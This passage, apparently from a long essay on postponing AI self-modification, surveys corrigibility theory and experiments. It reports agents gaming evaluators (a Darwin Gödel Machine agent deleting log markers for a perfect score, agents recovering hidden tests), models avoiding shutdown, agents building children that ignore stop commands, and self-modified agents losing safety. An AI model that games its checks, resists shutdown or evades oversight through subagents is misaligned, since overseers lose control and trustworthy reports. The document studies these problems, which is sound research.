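Less of the testing needs a self-modifying agent than the argument implies. A person can write bad edits to test whether a reviewer catches them. Loom's developer did something similar in his next project, described in *CAMBRIAN* (2026), where an agent generates a complete replacement for itself from a written specification. Before involving a language model, he ran a hand-made test program through the pipeline, following the principle "verify the environment before testing the organism". He explains that every agent tested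 in a broken environment will fail, and that the failures will be misleading.

That preparation helped when the first working agent generated a successor. The successor failed 5 of its 59 tests, and the agent rolled it back without help after receiving the report. The gate was right to reject the successor in this case at least, though an obvious fault in new code is easy to catch.

A hand-written edit can't imitate the cumulative effect of an agent's changes to its own code. If an agent makes a thousand small changes, each shaped by the last, nobody can predict the result and write it out as a test case. The early adopters are right that, to study this effect, someone has to run a self-modifying agent and observe what it does.

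It is less clear how much a weak agent would teach about a strong one. All six of Loom's bugs either interfered with acceptable edits or lost part of the record. As described, none let a harmful edit through. That may be because the agents produced so little worth promoting. One model read file after file and wrote nothing. The developer notes that an agent rewarded for adding tests could write a thousand worthless ones, and that he had not yet tried adversarial cases. Weak agents can expose broken machinery, but an agent too weak to think of cheating the reviewer gives little information about whether the controls would hold against a capable agent that was working around them.

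### Whether the line is arbitrary

The second group of critics doubts that there is anything clearly defined to postpone. Louis Bouchard, who writes about AI, gives an everyday example in *Your AI Can Improve Itself*. Each of his Claude Code skills ends with a step that reviews the conversation, identifies what went wrong and updates the skill's own instructions. This step takes a few lines of code. Bouchard says the skills have become noticeably better over several weeks, and he counts this process as one of the small loops that make up recursive self-improvement.

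A ban on self-modification that covers Bouchard's skills would forbid something many people find useful and harmless, and if the ban exempts them, its supporters need a reason to draw the line at a deeper layer. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) describes a range that runs from systems revising their own outputs, through adapting their harnesses and training on data they generated, to conducting AI research. It isn't obvious where in this range the danger starts.

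The objection also has a technical version. The forum post on AI rewriting its source code describes self-modification as a special case of arbitrary code execution, the power to run any program. An agent that is allowed to run any command can open and edit the files that contain its own harness, unless something prevents it. On this view, a developer who leaves the "self-modification" setting off but gives the agent unrestricted use of the command line hasn't postponed much.

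The technical point seems correct, but it concerns how to postpone rather than whether to. The developer can keep the harness in a folder that the agent's processes can't write to. A boundary within the range can be useful even if its exact position is debatable, just as a speed limit of 50 is useful even though 51 is almost as safe. For example, a rule could let the agent change its notes, require review for changes to prompts and tools, and forbid changes to permissions and tests.

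Supporters of postponing can also use this example for their own side. In Tallam's experiment, restoring the old instructions did not fully restore the old behaviour, which suggests that memory deserves more care than it usually gets. If ordinary agents already modify themselves in ways that nobody has tested, consistency might require testing those changes too, but it doesn't follow that the deeper changes should go ahead.

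Some builders let an agent's changes to itself take effect only between runs. Sanchez, in *When agents build agents*, describes experimental features of Pydantic AI, a toolkit for building agents. An agent can write itself a new capability, and the harness imports the code and runs static checks, which examine the code without running it. The new capability becomes available only on the next run, so the agent's set of capabilities stays fixed within a run.

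Sanchez justifies this rule by the money it saves, not by safety. Model providers charge less when the beginning of each request stays the same, and an agent that kept changing its tools would lose the discount. Still, the pause between runs is a natural time to require a check on new tools. On Monday the maintenance agent could write a tool for repairing bad bookings, and the developer could test it that evening before the next run loads it. But the rule doesn't require this test, and she would have no time for it if the agent started its own next run a second later. Sanchez's agents can sleep, wake in response to outside events and carry on after a restart, so the gap between runs need not involve a person.

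### Rivals who will not wait

The argument from competition is that a careful developer who postpones self-modification will fall behind a less careful one who doesn't, and the less careful developer will then set the direction. Anthropic makes a general form of this argument in *Claude's Constitution*, where it calls its own work on powerful AI a calculated bet because, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have developers focused on safety at the frontier than to leave that position to others.

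Anthropic is defending its decision to build powerful AI, not a decision to let agents rewrite themselves. To use that defense against postponing self-modification, a critic must also claim that a developer would lose its lead by refusing to allow it. The LessWrong entry on KANSI left open whether that is true.

A small calculation shows what the disagreement depends on. Suppose that a careful developer will lead unless it pauses. Let p be the chance that its system fails disastrously if it doesn't pause, and c the chance that checks during a pause would catch and fix the problem. Let q be the chance that a rival takes the lead because of the pause, and r the chance that the rival's system then fails disastrously. If both failures would be equally bad, pausing lowers the total risk when

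q · r + (1 − q) · p · (1 − c) < p

With p at 20%, c at 0.5 and r at 40%, pausing is safer as long as q is below a third. If the rival's system is certain to fail, q has to stay below about 11%. These figures are invented, and the calculation leaves out the ordinary drawbacks of delay. But it shows that "rivals will not wait" isn't a sufficient argument against pausing. The argument works only if the pause makes a large difference to who leads, the rival is far more dangerous, or the checks are nearly useless.

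The argument is much weaker for ordinary products. If another company's booking agent starts rewriting itself first, the tennis club's developer might lose some customers, but hurrying to do the same wouldn't prevent a disaster. She can weigh that risk, along with the other disadvantages of delay, against the harm that testing might prevent.

Competition also gives each developer a reason to hurry, but only because the others have the same reason. If each would wait provided the rest did, competition is at least as good an argument for agreeing to wait as it is for racing. The Beijing statement's red line on AI systems that copy or improve themselves was an attempt at such a common rule.

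### Whether useful agents have to adapt

The last complaint is that the agents worth having are those that learn from their work. Razzhigaev and colleagues observe that most harnesses stay fixed after their designers finish them, even though an agent's abilities increasingly depend on its harness. A fixed agent that sends every message twice will keep doing so until a person repairs it. Hope could repair itself, and the repair applied to everyone it dealt with afterwards.

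People who use agents every day will probably find this objection the most appealing. But it treats learning from experience and installing the result without a person's approval as the same thing. The maintenance agent could record the fault, write the repair and leave it for the developer to install. This would be somewhat slower, but she would still get most of the benefit of the agent's learning.

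The Ouroboros developers used frozen versions, with core evolution switched off, for the benchmark runs that beat the best previously reported scores on three tests. The scores are therefore evidence about a harness with a history of self-modification, but not about the safety or value of letting an agent continue to change itself while it works. A developer could let an agent develop in a sandbox, then freeze the best version, test it and deploy it.

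How much developers would lose by postponing depends on how well the agent can judge its own changes. Der Spiegel (2026) quotes a researcher named Yang as saying that "the real gap on the way to autonomous systems is verification". He argues that open-ended improvement may stop after the first round if an AI can't tell whether what it has built is good. The article also reports that Anthropic's developers have to check AI-written code line by line, because the AI too often invents something that doesn't work. As long as this is true, a developer has to inspect the changes anyway, so an agent that installs them without asking saves her very little time. As agents get better at checking their own work, waiting for her approval will take up a larger share of the time each change requires.

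## What the theory says about rewritten and successor agents

A ban on self-modification alone leaves a loophole, because the maintenance agent could build another agent instead of rewriting itself. Formal work treats both as one problem, in which an agent chooses its successor, meaning any later agent it brings about.

*Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of the problems facing agents that are part of the world they act on, compares choosing a successor to hiring. An employer has to worry about whether the person hired will do the job as intended. Unlike an employer, an agent can decide exactly what its successor is like, but the successor may be far more intelligent than the agent, and the job can go wrong even if the successor isn't malicious.

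Building a child agent still differs in practice from an agent rewriting itself, because it usually leaves two agents instead of one, and a stop command has to reach both.

### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes an agent that may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is beneficial. Its initial software contains an ordinary problem solver and a proof searcher. The searcher starts from axioms, statements that it accepts without proof, about the hardware, the initial code, the environment and the rewards. It then works as follows:

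1. The searcher produces a program that would change the software, together with an attempted proof.
2. The proof has to end in one particular theorem, that running this program now gives higher utility than leaving the software as it is.
3. If the proof succeeds, the machine runs the program, which may replace anything, including the proof searcher.

Utility here is typically the total reward the machine expects over the rest of its life. A machine that leaves its software as it is can still search for a better rewrite, so the proof also shows that waiting for one would not increase utility. Schmidhuber therefore calls the changes globally optimal.

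The guarantee is only as good as the axioms and the utility function. Schmidhuber, with Steunebrink and Thórisson, later warned that the goal might be flawed. The proof also doesn't show that the machine will obey. Schmidhuber notes that the utility formula takes into account the possibility of extending the machine's life. If the machine earns reward for as long as it runs, a rewrite that makes it harder to switch off could provably increase its utility.

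The machine also has to ignore every improvement it can't prove, either because its axioms are too weak or because the proof would take too long. Schmidhuber replies that if no proof exists, humans can't do much either. This is hard to accept as a rule for engineering, where people adopt useful changes every day because tests support them. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) show in *The Self-Improvement Problem* that, in principle, any fixed gate that relies on checking proofs misses infinitely many real improvements, even with a very simple measure of performance.

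The more immediate obstacle is writing the axioms. For the maintenance agent, they would have to describe formally how club members behave, how other companies' servers respond, and what a language model with billions of weights will write next, and nobody can write such a description. Practical descendants such as the Darwin Gödel Machine therefore still rewrite their own code, but they test changes on a benchmark instead of proving that they help. The benchmark gives evidence about a sample of tasks but doesn't guarantee how the agent will do on the rest.

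Another difficulty with formal proof is trust between versions of an agent. Before an agent changes how it reasons, it would ideally prove that whatever the new version proves will be true. But Löb's theorem implies that a consistent formal system of ordinary strength can't prove this even about itself. Weaver (2013) concludes in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* that the agent can't prove its present reasoning sound, let alone its successor's.

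Weaver's simplest remedy is to make the successor an assistant that only proves theorems and takes no actions. For a self-modifying agent, this could mean limiting which parts of its code it may rewrite. He also discusses an infinite series of acting agents, in which each can justify starting the next and their reasoning power never falls below a set level, though he finds the known constructions clever but rather unnatural. Language-model agents don't choose their actions by formal proof, so Löb's theorem is a remote concern for them. The remedy is more familiar, since a temporary child agent that reads release notes, returns a summary and can't change anything is close to Weaver's assistant.

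### When an agent would leave its goals alone

The Gödel machine judges each rewrite by its present utility function. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) examines what happens when an agent judges rewrites in other ways. In the paper's model, each action consists of something the agent does in the world and its choice of policy or utility function for the next step. An agent that leaves itself unchanged chooses its present one again.

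Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and receives a reward between 0 and 1 after each move. It discovers a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Whether it uses the bug depends on how it evaluates the future.

| Agent | Which utility function scores the future | Whose future actions it predicts | What it does about the bug |
|---|---|---|---|
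| Hedonistic | The one it will have by then | Its present self's or its modified self's, with the same result | Uses it, because every future then gets the top score |
| Ignorant | The present one | Its present self's | Is indifferent, and may modify itself by accident |
| Realistic | The present one | Its modified self's | Leaves it alone |

As an invented example, suppose honest play earns 0.6 per move, careless play earns 0.1, and each move counts 90% as much as the one before. The total is then ten times the reward per move. The hedonistic agent compares 6 for honest play with 10 for using the bug, so it uses the bug. The ignorant agent assumes it will keep playing well even if it modifies itself, so it values both options at 6. The realistic agent foresees that its modified self would have no reason to play well, so it values using the bug at only 1 by its present standards and keeps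 playing chess.

Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that intelligent agents tend to protect their goals, because a goal is more likely to be achieved if the agent's future self still pursues it. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2011) proved a version of this for an agent that modifies itself only when it expects a strict gain. Everitt and colleagues proved a stronger version for realistic agents. Even if such an agent breaks ties arbitrarily, every later version acts as well as the first would have, judged by the original utility function. The agent may still make harmless changes to itself, such as speeding up its calculations.

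The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The agent's first policy is optimal under the realistic way of evaluating the future.
- The agent knows what each possible self-modification would do.
- The utility function doesn't reward or punish self-modification as such, and the agent's beliefs about the environment don't depend on its modifications.

Even then, the result covers only the situations the agent actually reaches. It also doesn't rule out the chess agent tampering with the chess program so that the program reports wins that never happened.

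The second assumption is probably the hardest to satisfy in practice, since even a saved note can have unforeseen effects. An agent that can't foresee the effects of its changes may damage itself unintentionally, like the ignorant agent.

When the theorem does apply, a realistic agent protects the utility function it started with, even a mistaken one, and Everitt and colleagues say that it will resist its designers' attempts to change that function. If the designers meant the function to improve as the agent learned, the agent would want to turn itself into one that no longer learns. Anyone who wants safeguards to survive when an agent rewrites itself therefore has to make accepting correction part of what the agent protects.

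### The shutdown problem

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, tried to do this for the simplest kind of correction, an off switch. In their model, the agent takes a first action, the programmers either press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent takes a second action. One utility function, N, scores normal work, and another, S, scores shutting down properly. The task is to combine them into a single function that meets five conditions:

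1. The agent shuts down when someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent anyone from pressing the button.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or to cause someone else to press it.
4. It has an incentive to build subagents and successors only insofar as they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it maximises N.

The fourth condition applies both to an agent that rewrites itself and to one that builds children.

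The obvious way to combine the two is to score outcomes with N if nobody presses the button and with S if somebody does. But the two scales have to match. If shutting down scores too low, the agent will spend resources to keep people away from the button. If shutting down scores too high, the agent will try to get someone to press the button, perhaps by deliberately doing something alarming.

Stuart Armstrong, then at the Future of Humanity Institute, devised a technique called utility indifference to keep the two sides balanced. In the version that Soares and colleagues examined, the agent maximises

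U = N, if nobody presses the button

U = S + f(a), if somebody presses it

where a is the agent's first action and f is a correction term:

f(a) = E[N | no press, a] − E[S | press, a]

E stands for the value the agent expects on average. The correction adds what the agent would have expected from continuing its work and subtracts what it expects from shutting down. Its expected score is then the same whether or not anyone presses the button, so it won't give up any value to change the chance of a press. It still shuts down properly once the button is pressed, because its second action can't alter f.

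### Why the corrected agent neglects its children

Suppose the maintenance agent is going to create a persistent child that watches for new package releases, and can build it in two ways. Action A is slightly quicker but produces a child that ignores shutdown. Action B uses the extra time to add a working stop function.

| | Action A | Action B |
|---|---|---|
| Normal value, N | 100 | 99.9 |
| Shutdown value, S | −1,000 | 0 |
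| Correction, f | 1,100 | 99.9 |
| Shutdown value after correction | 100 | 99.9 |

The agent picks A. It expects 100 from A and 99.9 from B whether or not someone presses the button, so the chance of a press doesn't affect its choice. The correction for A is large because it compensates the agent in full for the severe damage that its child would do after a shutdown.

Without the correction, an agent that expected a press with 10% probability would value A at −10 and B at about 90, so it would choose the obedient child. But it would also lose almost 100 points whenever somebody pressed the button, so it would have a strong reason to prevent presses. The correction removes that reason, but it also removes the agent's reason to build children that obey the button.

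This is an instance of the sixth theorem in *Corrigibility*. The agent prefers the action with the higher normal value, however small its advantage and however bad its consequences after a shutdown. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes software for heavy machinery on a building site. The agent would not accept even the slightest inconvenience to make the machines halt when someone presses the shutdown button.

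The agent would be indifferent between children with and without a stop function if adding one carried no penalty. In ordinary software, a harness could give every child a stop function automatically, or make children without one harder to build than children with one. This would not solve the theoretical problem, but it would remove the 0.1 penalty that tips the choice in the example.

Soares and colleagues trace the failure to a tension between the fourth and fifth conditions. An agent that acts exactly like a maximiser of N until someone presses the button can't give up any N for the sake of a stop function. So a designer has to decide how much an agent should sacrifice to keep its successors obedient. Requiring it to sacrifice any amount is a poor answer, because the agent might then use enormous resources checking again and again that it could still shut down.

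The formula has a second fault. Suppose a coin is worth 10 to the agent if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so watching the toss is worth 5. The agent could build a small arm that presses the agent's shutdown button after tails. The formula values every plan by the cases in which the button isn't pressed. With the arm, those are only the cases where the coin lands heads, so the agent values this plan at 10. It would therefore build the arm, which breaks the third condition.

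### Repairs, and the trouble with defining a child

Armstrong's version of utility indifference avoids the failure with the child agent. But according to Soares and colleagues, it makes the agent act as if it held false beliefs, and so take bad gambles. For example, an agent that acts as if a coin were certain to land heads would bet everything on heads.

Another possible repair is to penalize the agent for building a child without a stop function. Soares and colleagues object that the agent would still have a reason to search for something that serves the same purpose as a child but falls outside the definition of one. In *The subagent problem is really hard*, Armstrong argues that the agent would have many ways to get around the definition. He asks whether a subagent could be a corporation, an employee, or a thousand pieces of code on different computers that occasionally communicate. If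 a rule defined subagents as things that plan and react, the agent could build something that didn't react in the way the rule specified.

Armstrong adds that subagents undermine many other restrictions. An agent limited to a fixed amount of computing can use some of it to build a subagent with the same goal and no such limit. Even an agent whose goal is to turn itself off has no particular reason to turn off the subagents it has built.

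Armstrong's argument is strongest against a rule that a very capable agent is trying to evade. A developer who postpones persistent child agents in a product can use a rougher definition, such as any process, scheduled job or password that outlasts the task. That definition would miss the employee on his list, but it would cover most of what the maintenance agent is likely to create.

A developer can also define shutdown by its result, without first listing what counts as a subagent's stop function. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) requires that the human's instruction lead to shutdown, which includes the shutdown of subagents. Under such a definition, the maintenance agent has not shut down if its release-watcher is still running. The developer then knows what to test for, but someone still has to find every subagent, and a definition alone doesn't give an agent a motive to meet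 it.

In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman (2019) argues that an agent will usually prefer a subagent it can stop, even if that takes some extra resources, because it may want to redirect the subagent later. Holtman calls this an emergent incentive and assumes that it will be enough to satisfy the fourth condition. He concedes that his agents avoid only some kinds of unstoppable subagent. In one of his examples, they have no incentive to give a stop function to a subagent that produces petrol-car engines. The assumption also seems weak because a parent that can stop its child for its own purposes won't necessarily do so when a person asks.

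Holtman also suggests arranging the market for components so that subagents with stop functions are always cheaper to build than subagents without them. This applies the idea behind the automatic stop function above to a whole economy.

#### Giving the shutdown goal a veto

In 2024 the alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed building the agent from two parts that must agree on every action. One part maximises N and acts as if the button were certain to stay unpressed. The other maximises S and acts as if someone were certain to press it. Both treat the button's state as something nothing can influence. If they don't agree, the agent takes a default action.

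Each part expects to be right about the button, so both accept a deal that gives whichever part is right full control after the first action. Before then, either part can veto any action it considers worse than the default. Suppose the default is worth 50 under N and 0 under S. The shutdown part vetoes action A because −1,000 is worse than 0. Action B gives 99.9 under N and is no worse than the default under S, so it can go ahead. The parent gives up 0.1 for the stop function, which the corrected agent refused to do.

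The proposal covers only a small model and leaves much unsolved. If the shutdown part judges doing nothing to be safest, it may veto everything, and the agent will be useless. Someone still has to write a shutdown function that recognises a disobedient child, so Armstrong's difficulty remains. The two parts also act on incompatible beliefs about the button, and an outsider with more accurate beliefs might exploit this by offering them bets. Wentworth was least sure of his claim that the agent would not try to manipulate the button.

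#### Why copies might stay obedient

The philosopher Elliott Thornley takes a different approach to shutdown. Thorstad (2026) explains in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that Thornley proved a result about agents with a shutdown button. Under six assumptions, an agent will reliably prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects without a press to what it expects after one, and will cause the press if it has the opposite preference. Thornley therefore wants agents that are neutral about how long they run and have preferences only between outcomes in which they run for the same length of time.

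Thornley admits that it is hard to ensure that neutral agents always prefer to create children that people can shut down. But an AI system can copy itself by copying a long list of numbers, and the copy of a neutral agent is also neutral. To make a capable child that isn't neutral, the agent would have to change those numbers in the right way, which would probably require a training process. The parent would then have its own problem of getting the child to do what it wanted. Thornley adds that a neutral agent won't give anything up to make an early shutdown less likely, so it won't do so to build children secretly, and people should find any attempt easy to notice.

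This argument is plausible for exact copies of a model but weaker for the agents people run today, whose behaviour also depends on prompts, memory, tools and permissions. The maintenance agent could start a child with the same weights, tell it never to stop watching for releases, and run it on a schedule that the developer's stop command doesn't affect. It could also start a child that uses another company's model, and neither child would need training.

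### What a checker can and cannot decide

An outside check might ensure that an agent's successors are obedient if the agent's own motives can't. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* combines a method for building the agent with an analysis of what a checker can do.

Nayebi's agent has five utility functions, for deferring to people, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task. They are weighted so that doing the task better can never compensate for failing on the other four. The model includes an action for starting a child agent, and an agent counts as corrigible only if all its children, and their children, are corrigible too. Nayebi proves an upper limit on the probability of failure even when the agent has learned its values imperfectly, and this limit rises with the size of the errors.

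Nayebi defines the action for starting a child so that the child inherits its parent's values. So the proof doesn't show that an agent free to build any child would choose an obedient one. It supports the narrower policy that if agents may start children at all, the designer should decide what those children are like.

Nayebi then supposes that an attacker has altered the agent. No program can decide, for every possible altered agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. This follows from Alan Turing's proof that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given program will ever finish. For any program P, someone could build an agent that runs P and disables its own stop button when P finishes. This agent violates corrigibility only if P finishes, so a program that could check every agent would also solve the halting problem.

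The question becomes manageable if the checker considers only a fixed number of steps. Nayebi shows that, for a reasonable number of steps, a method using random sampling can decide, with a small chance of error, whether the agent could violate corrigibility within them. The result doesn't cover any later steps. The check can cover the entire run of a temporary child agent that must finish within a thousand steps, but a persistent child eventually runs past any fixed limit, so the developer would have to keep repeating the check.

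Moser and colleagues find a similar limit for a gate that decides whether to accept an agent's changes to itself. They call a gate sound if it accepts only improvements, and complete if it never rejects one. A gate can be sound by rejecting every change or complete by accepting every change, but no automatic gate that always reaches a decision can be both in full generality.

The proof constructs a change that runs the gate on itself and then does the opposite of what the gate's decision implies, so it performs badly if accepted and would have performed well if rejected. Making the gate random doesn't help as long as its error rate is limited, and keeping the gate's code secret only makes the bad case harder to find. The theorem doesn't apply to a gate that consults a person, but it also doesn't show that the person would decide correctly.

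Time limits again restore the guarantee, but only for what the gate measures within the limit. Imagine an agent that can solve all 20 tasks in a benchmark, but none within the time limit. Its true score is 20 and its measured score is 0. Each update makes the agent fast enough on one task but unable to solve another. After ten updates, it solves ten tasks within the limit and fails the other ten. Its measured score has risen at every step, from 0 to 10, while its true score has fallen from 20 to 10, even though no update was designed to deceive the gate. Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer limit, which would reveal the loss.

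None of this shows that a particular gate will fail. Moser and colleagues describe their results as worst cases and acknowledge that the underlying mathematics is old. A developer can still restrict the kinds of change an agent may propose, or reject everything she can't check and accept the loss of some good changes. But no universal checker can make it safe to allow arbitrary changes.

### Ideal agents and language models

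Most of these models describe agents that perfectly maximise a utility function. A language-model agent has no explicit utility function, and nobody has shown that it behaves as if it had one. Nayebi says the five-part design is not a ready-made solution for current language models. Soares and colleagues expected an eventual theory of corrigibility to look nothing like their framework.

Thorstad argues that even an agent that maximises its goals need not resist shutdown. Staying switched on helps with many individual goals, but an agent may have several, including respect for what people want, and together they could give it more reason to shut down than to stay on. He wants people who expect catastrophic resistance to say what goals they assume and how the agent weighs them.

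The evidence from language models is mixed. In an experiment Thorstad discusses, Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models, all released in 2025, avoided shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. Telling the models to comply reduced this rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later found that explaining exactly how to shut down eliminated the behaviour in three models. Thorstad reads most of these results as evidence against widespread resistance. The tasks were harmless, and the experiment did not test whether a model would build a child that obeys shutdown, so it has little bearing on the fourth condition.

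The gap between ideal agents and real ones weakens the reassuring theorems as much as the alarming ones. If a language-model agent doesn't maximise anything, we can't use the theorem about neglected children to predict that it will leave out a stop function to save a moment's work, or the theorem about realistic agents to predict that it will keep its goals when it rewrites itself. This objection applies less to the undecidability results, because they concern programs in general and don't require an agent to have goals. No universal checker exists for agents that can write and run any program, as a language model with unrestricted use of the command line can.

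## What experiments found when agents changed themselves

The tennis club's developer can't learn from theorems about ideal agents whether the agent she tested in March will behave the same way in June. To find out, someone has to test an agent, let it change itself, and test it again. Researchers have been doing this with language-model agents since 2025. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, identifies the main question as whether an agent stays safe as it keeps storing and reusing what it has learned.

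In most of these experiments, the evaluator selects changes based only on how well the agent does its tasks. The researchers test safety separately, and those results don't affect which changes are kept.

### A perfect score from an agent that removed the evidence

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-documented case of an agent defeating its evaluator. The system keeps an archive of coding agents and picks a parent from it in each round, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring. The parent reads the logs of its own test run, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code, which produces a new agent. The new agent joins the archive if it can still edit code.

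The agents could change their tools, prompts and way of working. The underlying model's weights stayed fixed, as did the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive. Everything ran in a sandbox with time limits.

The main runs scored agents on programming tasks. In a separate run, Zhang and colleagues tried to use the system to fix a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model that powered the agents. When its context became very long, the model sometimes wrote a command and its result as plain text without running anything. In one example, it wrote that six tests had passed when it had run none.

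To measure this, the researchers had the agent's code write markers into the log whenever the agent actually used a tool. A checking program then looked for those markers in the model's own text, where they could only be imitations. On each task, an agent could earn one point for producing no imitations and, if it earned that point, a second for using a tool in every call to the model. The final score was the average over three tasks, with a maximum of 2.

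The run lasted 150 rounds. Agent 96 scored 1.67 without cheating. Its ancestors had improved the logging to make fake tool use easier to detect, then tried remedies such as deleting the fake passages from the output.

Agent 114 scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications in its line of descent, but it had not solved the problem. It had replaced the markers with a record in a different format, despite instructions not to change them. As a result, the checker could no longer recognise imitations and found none.

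Zhang and colleagues monitored code changes during their experiments and could trace each agent's ancestry through the archive. The edit that produced agent 114 clearly deletes the lines with the markers. Anyone who looked only at the scores would have chosen agent 114 over agent 96.

The researchers had hidden the checking program from the agents during self-modification. But the checker relied on a log, and the agents could edit the code that wrote it. The tennis club's developer could make the same mistake by locking the double-booking test while letting the maintenance agent rewrite the code that reports bookings to that test.

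Zhang and colleagues did see less of this kind of gaming when they hid the checker from the agents. Agent 114 may not have been trying to fool anyone. The edit looks like an attempt to tidy up the log, but a system that selects by score will keep an accident that raises the score as readily as a deliberate cheat. With one run and three tasks per agent, the experiment can't show how often this happens.

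A later system, described in *Hyperagents* (2026), also lets agents change how they improve themselves. Its designers kept the final test tasks away from the agents but acknowledge that an agent could still game the measure used during training.

When Roesner and Kohno (2026) ran Hyperagents with Claude Sonnet 4.5 for *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, the agent sometimes recovered hidden tests and reference answers from the version history of the programming tasks. The designers of Hyperagents confirmed the problem and the proposed fix. Roesner and Kohno found the same leak in the Darwin Gödel Machine, though they think the older models in the original experiments may never have exploited it. An evaluator can therefore become unreliable even if its code stays the same, because a more capable model may find a weakness that earlier models missed.

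### Safety before and after self-modification

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested several existing self-improvement methods for safety as well as performance. They call it "misevolution" when an agent's changes to itself have undesirable or harmful results that nobody intended. They examined changes to the agent's weights, memory, tools and workflow (the sequence of steps it follows to do a task).

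The table gives the results that have before-and-after figures. The computer-control figures come from *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026).

| What changed | Safety measure | Before | After | After an attempted repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of an agent that controls a computer | Unsafe tasks completed | 39.5% | 55.3% | No figure |
| Memory of a coding agent | Harmful requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
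| Memory of a coding agent | Harmful requests fulfilled | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow of a coding agent | Harmful requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow of a coding agent | Harmful requests fulfilled | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The repairs recovered between about a fifth and two fifths of what the agents had lost. All of them were simple, and most only added an instruction, so better ones may well exist.

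#### Weights

In the Absolute-Zero method, a model sets itself coding problems and trains on its attempts to solve them. Shao and colleagues tested several models trained this way, along with a larger one trained on planning tasks in environments it had generated. On standard sets of harmful requests and risky situations, every model was less safe than the one it started from.

They also repeated the training on two of the smaller models and tested them every ten steps for 200 steps. Safety declined gradually, even when the self-generated training data contained nothing explicitly harmful. A short round of safety training afterwards raised one model's rate of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level.

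The computer-control agent in the table, SEAgent, chose its own training tasks, concentrating on its recent failures. After training, it carried out harmful instructions it had previously refused and no longer avoided phishing sites.

#### Memory

The coding agent in the table, SE-Agent, has a nearly identical name but works differently. Its model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, kept the same weights throughout. Over three rounds of ordinary programming tasks, the agent summarised what had worked and saved the summaries as strategies. Shao and colleagues then tested it on requests for harmful code with those strategies in its context.

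The agent's refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4% in three rounds, a drop that a developer who tested only the first version would have missed. But the study compared an agent with saved strategies to one with no memory at all. Some of the drop may have come from adding a lot of text about solving programming problems, regardless of who wrote it. Testing a third version with unrelated notes of the same length would have helped separate the effect of the added text from the effect of the agent writing its own strategies.

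The researchers also looked at agents that learn the wrong lesson from success. They wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of past actions and their ratings. In one medical case, earlier patients had responded well to reassurance, so when a user had been shot, the agent reassured them and suggested deep breathing.

The researchers tested seven models this way and averaged the results over three runs. Models including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose a harmful but previously successful action in more than 60% of cases. None did so without the memory. Telling the agents to treat memories as references and decide independently cut the average rate from 71.8% to 51.4%. Because the researchers wrote these histories to encourage the harmful choice, the rates don't show what agents would remember on their own.

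A simulation of customer service comes closer to that. The model, Qwen2.5-72B, dealt with users for 100 rounds and stored its experiences, and the researchers gave it ten test questions every ten rounds. Its behaviour stayed stable until round 60, when its safety collapsed. Between rounds 50 and 60, it had received a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund and concluded that refunds earn high ratings.

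A developer who runs occasional tests could catch the gradual decline from self-training, but a sudden change like this one could happen just after a test and go unnoticed until the next. However, the sudden change was seen in only one simulation, and each test had ten questions, so a single different answer moves the result by ten percentage points.

#### Tools

Shao and colleagues tested how agents make and reuse tools by giving eight models 25 pairs of tasks. In each pair, the agent had a reason to write a tool in the first task and could reuse it in the second, where security mattered. On average, 65.5% of the second tasks went wrong, ranging from 56% for the best model to 76% for the worst. Sometimes the tool was insecure, and sometimes the agent used a sound tool without the necessary checks.

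In one of the more realistic cases, an agent wrote a tool for finding personal details in customer data, such as names and phone numbers. When it later reused the tool on medical records, it left in ages and postcodes that could help identify a patient.

The researchers also offered six models external software that contained hidden malicious code. The best model refused only 7.28% of this software, but it refused 69% when told to assess safety before accepting anything.

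These are serious failures, but they don't show that the agents became less safe, because an agent that wrote a new tool for every task might make many of the same mistakes. The results suggest that a developer should review tools that an agent writes or imports, and review them again when the agent uses them for a new purpose.

#### Workflow

In the workflow experiment, a program spent 20 rounds searching for a better workflow to solve programming problems, judging each one by its score on those problems. The model's weights did not change. In the winning workflow, which looks harmless, the model produces three separate answers and another step picks the best.

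Shao and colleagues found that the last step of the workflow could select a more detailed answer even when it was more dangerous. For example, it might choose an attempt that contained a working piece of harmful software over one that only imitated it. The agent refused only 36.3% of harmful requests at the start, and it became considerably less safe.

A human engineer could easily have added the same step to raise the same score, so the workflow result may have less to do with self-modification than with optimizing a system for a measure that ignores safety. Self-modification still makes the problem harder to manage, because an agent can make such changes much more often and without anyone thinking about them first.

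### When the overseer watches the wrong layer

The memory results fit a claim that Tallam makes about oversight, that it fails when people watch a shallower layer than the one that changed. For an agent with five layers, from its original training up to its memory and any later changes to its weights, Tallam defines the total change between two times as

D = Σ αₗ · dₗ

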